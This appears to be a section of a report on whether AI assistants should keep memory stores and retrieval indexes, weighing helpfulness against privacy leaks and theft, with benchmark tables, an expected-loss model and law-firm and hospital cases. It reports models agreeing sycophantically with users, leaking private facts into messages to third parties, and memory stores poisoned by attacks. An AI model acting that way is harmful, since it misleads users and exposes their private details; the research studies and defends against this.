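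Deleting memories need not make an assistant less useful. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models short lists of memories along with a question. In 200 cases, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and they distorted the typical model's answer 53% of the time. In another 200, the question called for a neutral answer but a stored belief or trait could lead the model to agree with the user, and the typical model did so 97% of the time. These cases came from a software search for ones that made models fail, so the rates in everyday use must be much lower. *PersistBench* also tested whether memories were relevant, not how old they were, so its results support removing irrelevant memories more than they support expiry dates.

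Keeping less data can also make attacks harder to investigate and reverse. McKinsey relied on its records to find that nobody else had accessed client data in Lilli, and an operator that deletes its access logs after a month could not investigate an intrusion that began earlier. Restoring a poisoned memory store requires a backup from before the attack. An operator can keep a log of who opened which record for longer than the record itself, provided the log does not copy the text. A backup has to contain the text, so an operator that can restore last month's memories still holds the ones that users have deleted since.

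## Weighing usefulness against concentrated exposure

A memory store or retrieval index is worth keeping if the benefit of better answers outweighs the harm that keeping it is expected to add through leaks and theft. Only the added harm counts, because a thief could still go after the old chats or original documents without it.

### Helpful answers and leaked details

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, measured helpfulness and disclosure in the same tests. They gave an assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna 729 invented tasks, each of which required a message to someone else. The stored facts included details that belonged in the message and details that did not. For example, a message telling a hotel about a traveller's late arrival would need the flight time but not a recent diagnosis. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged how helpful each message was and what it disclosed.

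The table compares an assistant without memory, one given the stored text itself, three existing memory systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG), and MilaMem, the researchers' prototype. In the last row, another model checked each memory that MilaMem retrieved and withheld sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them.

| System | Disallowed details disclosed | Tasks with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful with no leak |
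|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Everything in the context | 50.8% | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| HippoRAG | 53.3% | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.7% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the recall rule | 16.7% | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Putting everything in the context nearly tripled the share of helpful messages, but the assistant disclosed half of the details it should have withheld. MilaMem with the recall rule disclosed a third as much and was still helpful in 70% of tasks. Some of the reduction in disclosures came from MilaMem itself. Adding the rule halved MilaMem's disclosures and lowered its helpfulness by about five percentage points.

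The last column ranks the systems differently because it counts only messages that are helpful and leak nothing. With everything in the context, 94.7% of messages were helpful, but 69.3% of those leaked something, so only 29% (0.947 × 0.307) counted. Without memory, only a third of messages were helpful, but almost none of those leaked, so the assistant with no memory scores higher on this measure than the one that sees everything.

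That ranking treats a useless message and a helpful message with a leak as equally bad, and many people would disagree. Suppose instead that each task with a leak cancels out c helpful messages, so that a system's score is its share of helpful messages minus c times its share of tasks with a leak. Among no memory, everything in the context and MilaMem with the rule, the best choice then depends on c:

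| Cost of a leak, in helpful messages | Best of the three |
|---|---|
| Less than about 0.66 | Everything in the context |
| About 0.66 to 1.25 | MilaMem with the recall rule |
| More than about 1.25 | No memory |

A user who reads every draft and deletes what does not belong can give little weight to leaks. If the assistant sends messages on its own and one of them could reveal an illness to an employer, the harm from a single leak probably outweighs the benefit of many good drafts.

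Goel and colleagues ran each system once, in one configuration, and did not compare the judging model's scores with human judgments, so small differences in the table mean little. Stored facts also mattered in their tasks. When the researchers asked about earlier conversations in the LoCoMo test, the assistant answered 0.7% of questions correctly without memory and 74% to 94% with it. On mathematics, science and programming tasks, no memory system raised accuracy by more than 1.33 percentage points. Someone who mostly uses an assistant for such tasks gains almost no accuracy from a memory store.

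Giving the model the whole conversation history also works badly when the history is long. On the two longest sets of conversations, roughly 500,000 and a million tokens, the assistant that read as much of the history as would fit answered about 30% of questions correctly, while those that searched a store answered 44% to 60% correctly.

### Leaks that accumulate

A user who sends many messages gives the assistant many chances to disclose the same fact. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how these leaks build up. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each and asked models to write messages for them to recipients such as landlords, doctors and loan officers. In a typical task, about 7 facts were necessary to share and 84 were inappropriate. GPT-5 labelled the facts while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy,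 and the researchers counted only facts on which all three agreed.

A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it at least once in any task where it should have stayed private. This measures how much has leaked after long use, so it is much higher than the rate for a single message. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, it leaked 25.1%. If every fact had the same independent chance of leaking in each run, five runs would have exposed about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵). The lower observed rate suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly while others stayed private.

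| Model | Facts leaked at least once, over five runs | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, partly because it shared the least information overall. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be more careful, it also left out more of the facts that the recipient needed. Models usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. For example, one message told a financial aid office about a change in the user's finances but also included the new dose of a blood pressure drug. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that serve several users, found a similar pattern. Private details attached to relevant evidence reached people who should not have seen them 15.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for personal facts unrelated to the task.

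Mireshghallah and colleagues also kept the necessary facts constant while adding inappropriate ones. GPT-5's leaks rose steadily, but the share of necessary facts it included stayed the same. In this test, storing unneeded facts added risk without any benefit.

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the people were invented. But GPT-5.6 Luna, released later, still disclosed half of the forbidden details in HEAMS, so newer models have not eliminated the problem. Training can reduce leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept them below 5% after 48 tasks on the same benchmark, compared with about 26% for the original small model, Qwen3-4B.

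Training for other purposes can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse*, by Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), trained models on 3,000 office tasks in which the assistant freely used any information it could reach but never violated privacy. The models' accuracy at keeping information private then fell by a relative average of 15% on the CIMemories tests and 70% on a test of agents using tools. Training on the same requests with an assistant that asked before looking things up changed scores by less than 1.5%. Training on customer-support conversations also weakened privacy, although ordinary tests of safety and ability showed little change. A company that adapts a model to its own work should therefore measure leaks again, because the memory store may no longer be useful enough to justify its risk.

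### What users gain from memory

Benchmarks count correct answers, and users may not care about all of them. In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 people wrote to an AI diary companion from November 2025 to February 2026. The software randomly gave each session one of seven kinds of memory. The smallest was a summary of past conversations, and the others added more, up to the entire history, either in the context or through search.

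With more memory, the companion's accuracy on direct questions about the past rose from 19.7% to 70.1% on existing benchmarks. Among the 29 people with usable ratings, however, every larger memory changed satisfaction by less than 0.06 standard deviations compared with the summary alone. The full history required 22 times as much input.

Memory was relevant in only about 3.5% of sessions, such as when a user mentioned music that the companion had recommended earlier. Among 48 sessions where the user raised something from the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply used the memory well. That estimate is uncertain (plausible range 0.12 to 0.98), and a session that was going well for other reasons might also have produced a better reply. Every version included a summary, so the experiment did not measure what users would lose without any memory.

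*Personalization Matters* (2026), a test of a shopping assistant, fills part of that gap. It reports that the assistant found suitable products about as well with a summary alone as with a summary and retrieved conversations, and that removing memory lowered the scores. Both studies favour a short profile over a searchable archive, at least for chat and shopping.

Rare details can still matter a great deal. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results the user had once uploaded, and the nurse agreed. A short summary might easily have left those results out. The value of a large personal store may lie mostly in a few such occasions, which would barely affect average satisfaction scores.

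Distrust also makes memory less useful, because an assistant can do less for users who share less with it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews about ChatGPT's memory in which users valued continuity and not having to repeat themselves, but some shared less or disguised details to protect their privacy.

### What workers gain from company-wide search

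The largest trials of workplace assistants measure more than search. In late 2024, the British government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 employees for three months. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that participants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% did not want to go back to working without it. The government's report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), warned that Copilot's search could bring up files that employees had been given access to by mistake. Most organisations in the trial kept web access off and used only internal data, which also removed one way for hostile web pages to reach the assistant.

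A randomised experiment gives firmer but smaller figures. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) compared workers who received an assistant in their email, document and meeting software with workers who did not. Time spent on email fell by 1.4 hours a week among everyone given access. For those who used the assistant, the 2025 version estimated a saving of three hours. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* says the 2026 revision, which covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms, lowered this to about two hours. There was no clear change in how many tasks people completed. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of searching company files from that of drafting and summarising email.

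Direct evidence on search comes from small studies. *A survey* (2026) timed employees in five departments as they searched 2,300 internal web pages for answers, first without a chatbot and then with one that searched the same pages. The chatbot cut the time by about 80% for simple questions and 90% for questions that needed several pages. Both rounds used the same questions, so anyone who had already found the answers would have been faster the second time. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (2026) also found that a search assistant shortened tasks for staff who used an energy company's manuals and procedures, but warned against treating results from a pilot as lasting.

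Both small studies used instructions and reference pages, which many employees need but few thieves would want. They show that indexing such documents can save time, but not that adding the chief executive's mail or the personnel files would save much more.

### An illustrative model of expected loss

A simple calculation can show when dividing a store reduces the risk of theft. The figures here are invented for illustration and don't describe any real company.

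Let p be the yearly chance of a break-in that copies a whole store, and n the number of records in it. Suppose that the value of the stolen records to a thief grows as n to the power a. If a = 1, each extra record adds the same value. If a is greater than 1, the records are worth more together because a thief can link them. The expected loss from one store is

p × nᵃ

If the owner splits the records into k equal stores with separate defences, each store holds n/k records, and the total expected loss is

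k × p × (n/k)ᵃ = p × nᵃ × k^(1−a)

Splitting therefore multiplies the expected loss by k^(1−a). With a = 1.5 and k = 4, this is 4^(−0.5), or one half.

Suppose that a store of 10,000 records has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. Its value is 10,000^1.5, or 1,000,000 units, so the expected loss is 10,000 units a year. Each of four smaller stores holds 2,500 records worth 125,000 units, and its expected loss is 1,250. The four together lose 5,000. (A thief who broke into two of them could link their records, but this adds only about 1% if the break-ins are independent.)

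| Arrangement | Chance of a break-in at each store | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One store | 1% | 10,000 |
| Four separate stores | 1% | 5,000 |
| Four separate stores, more weakly defended | 2% | 10,000 |
| Four stores with one shared password | 1% | About 39,400 |
| One store, better defended | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| One store with half the records deleted | 1% | About 3,500 |

The gain from splitting one large store into smaller ones disappears if each small store is twice as easy to break into as the large one. That could easily happen if four departments run their own databases and none has a security specialist.

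Shared passwords do more damage. If the same administrator password opens all four stores, a thief who steals it from any one of them gets everything. The chance that at least one of the four fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, so the expected loss is almost four times that of the single store. If just one break-in in seven reaches all four stores, splitting gains nothing, because the rare large losses offset the savings from the smaller ones.

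The exponent a matters as much as the defences. Splitting does not change the expected loss at a = 1, and increases it below 1. A thief who needs only one working password gains little from finding a hundred, and with a = 0.5, four stores that each contain some passwords would double the expected loss. The invented value of 1.5 assumes strong linking. MemJoin and similar experiments show that links between records reveal secrets, but they do not measure how a thief's gain grows with the size of a store, so nobody can look up the right exponent for a law firm or a hospital.

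The model leaves out the extra effort that thieves may put into a larger store, which would make p rise with n and strengthen the case for splitting. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be, so a company that could survive losing one client's files but not everyone's may prefer four stores even when a = 1.

### The case for a central store

The strongest argument for a central store is that one team can defend it well. In the model, halving the chance of a break-in achieves as much as splitting the data into four, and it may cost less than running four systems.

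Central rules are also easier to apply consistently. If a person's memories are shared by several assistants that each decide what to reveal, the memories are only as safe as the least careful assistant. Goel and colleagues therefore argue that the memory system should enforce the limits on behalf of its user. In another HEAMS test, they put poisoned entries into MilaMem and counted how often these changed the assistant's answers. The assistant resisted 40% of the attacks with no checks, and 88.6% with checks on what entered the store and what came out. They wrote the checks using examples from the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks.

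An owner can apply one set of rules to several separate stores, which weakens this argument. But the software that applies the rules usually needs access to every store, so a thief who takes over that software or its account can get into all of them, as with a shared password.

Central search should also give better answers. In Mouzouni's test, separate department connectors missed documents that a single collection supplied. A lawyer who does not know that the firm handled a similar dispute ten years ago would not know to ask the right department for it. Some of a store's most useful answers come from links between records that nobody thought to look for, but those links also make the store valuable to a thief. Dividing records to prevent linking therefore makes the store both less useful to its owner and less valuable to a thief.

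### The case for smaller or scattered stores

Deleting records can protect more than dividing them. In the model, deleting half the records cuts the expected loss by about 65%, because the remaining records have fewer others to link to. Deletion also needs no extra passwords or databases, but choosing which half to delete is difficult.

*Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) tested whether software can choose which conversations to store. The study used 20 invented users with up to 20 months of conversations. For one user, travel planning might be a honeymoon project that continued over many sessions, while for another it was a passing question. When the software was told which sessions each user would need again and ignored the rest, it kept considerably more useful information in a store of fixed size. When it had to predict this, it gained only a little. General rules such as "save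 travel plans" would keep too much for some people and too little for others.

Rules against storing sensitive subjects have a similar drawback. HEAMS tested MilaMem with instructions never to keep facts from one category, such as health or finance. MilaMem later recalled at most 16% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost 16% of the permitted ones. Two thirds of the facts it blocked were ones the user had allowed. Rules that forbade other categories blocked half of the health facts. A user who relies on an assistant to remember a medical condition may find that a cautious filter has discarded it.

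The owner can instead keep everything and show the model less of it. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, using the PersistBench cases, in which memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. Distortion occurred in 56.2% of cases on average when the model received all memories in a plain list, and in 24.4% when it received only those whose embeddings closely matched the question. But in other cases, where a memory would have helped, the rate at which the model failed to use it properly rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. A question about dinner, for example, may not closely match an entry about medication that rules out certain foods.

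Grouping the same memories under headings such as health and work was a milder intervention. It reduced distortion by 8.8 percentage points on average, and failures to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7%. Grouping does not protect against theft, because the store and the context still contain every memory. To improve answers and also reduce the loss from a theft, an owner has to present memories carefully and keep fewer of them.

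### A personal assistant

One login opens every part of a personal memory store, so the owner gains more from keeping it short than from dividing it. The diary and shopping studies suggest that a summary provides most of the everyday benefit, and CIMemories suggests that unneeded facts only add to the leaks.

The traveller might let the assistant remember a seat preference, a dietary restriction and the current project, but not a home address or the fact of living alone. Storing those last two details would save a little typing but would also help a burglar. The dietary restriction is sensitive too, but forgetting it could cause harm. People who would otherwise have to explain a disability or a long illness in every conversation have more to gain from memory, and may reasonably accept more risk.

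Separate project memories still help against leaks within conversations. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), an interview study of AI-assisted software development, the 20 participants tended to prefer memory of a project to memory of themselves. Remembering how a program is organised helps with the next day's work, but remembering the programmer's age or background seldom does.

The risk changes when the assistant starts writing to other people. A diagnosis it once mentioned only in private answers to the person concerned could end up in an email to a landlord, which cannot be taken back. A recall rule like the one in HEAMS is worth its small drawback here, and so is reading each draft before it goes out. Letting the assistant send messages without review makes sense only if the store contains little that would do harm if it reached the wrong person.

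### A law firm's index

A law firm could keep a separate index for each client or case with little inconvenience, because a lawyer working for one client usually has no reason to read another's papers. Within a case, the lawyer needs every letter, draft and note together, because a useful answer may depend on a contradiction between two of them. Dividing the case file would protect it but also make it less useful to the lawyer.

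Under the expected-loss model, this division may hardly reduce the average loss. The strong links are within each case, and a thief learns little about one client's patent from another client's divorce, so the exponent across clients may be close to 1. The division would still limit how much one break-in could expose, which may decide whether the firm survives it. Links between clients are stronger for a firm that advises on many takeovers, because a thief could trade on several of them at once.

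The firm could keep a central index of published judgments, standard contracts and advice with the clients' details removed. This would preserve much of the benefit of learning from old cases. The facts of a dispute can identify the parties even when names are removed, so a lawyer would have to check each document, and a busy firm may not have time. A small firm may also be safer with one well-managed system than with dozens of databases that nobody watches.

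### A hospital's index

Clinicians need nearly complete records, but usually for one patient at a time. An assistant can fetch that patient's record from the existing system when a clinician opens it, without building a searchable index of all patients. The clinician loses little, and a thief who copies the assistant's own storage does not get every diagnosis in the hospital.

Within one patient's record, the hospital should be wary of filters that withhold whatever seems unnecessary. A missed allergy or drug interaction could injure the patient, and the doctor is already entitled to see that information. The case for filtering is stronger when the assistant writes to someone outside the clinical team. HEAMS included 143 healthcare tasks, which concerned messages written for an individual user, not hospital staff. With everything in the context, 78% of those messages leaked something, and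 20% were helpful without any leak. With MilaMem and the recall rule, 28% leaked something, and 56% were helpful without any leak. Without memory, 40% were helpful without any leak. A letter to an insurer or an employer resembles these tasks more closely than a question about treatment does.

A hospital can't divide access by department as strictly as a law firm can by client, because a casualty doctor may need anyone's record in an emergency. It can instead let staff open records outside their usual patients, ask for a reason and review the log afterwards. That deters curious employees but not a thief with a stolen login, so the system should also limit how many records one account can open in an hour.

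Some work requires searching across patients, such as finding people who received a faulty implant. The hospital can run those searches in its main record system, under a few specially authorised accounts, and give the general assistant an index of treatment guidelines and procedures. Scattering patient records across departmental databases would be a poor way to reduce concentration, because the same patient appears in several of them and a thief who wants one person's diagnosis would only need to break into the least secure one.
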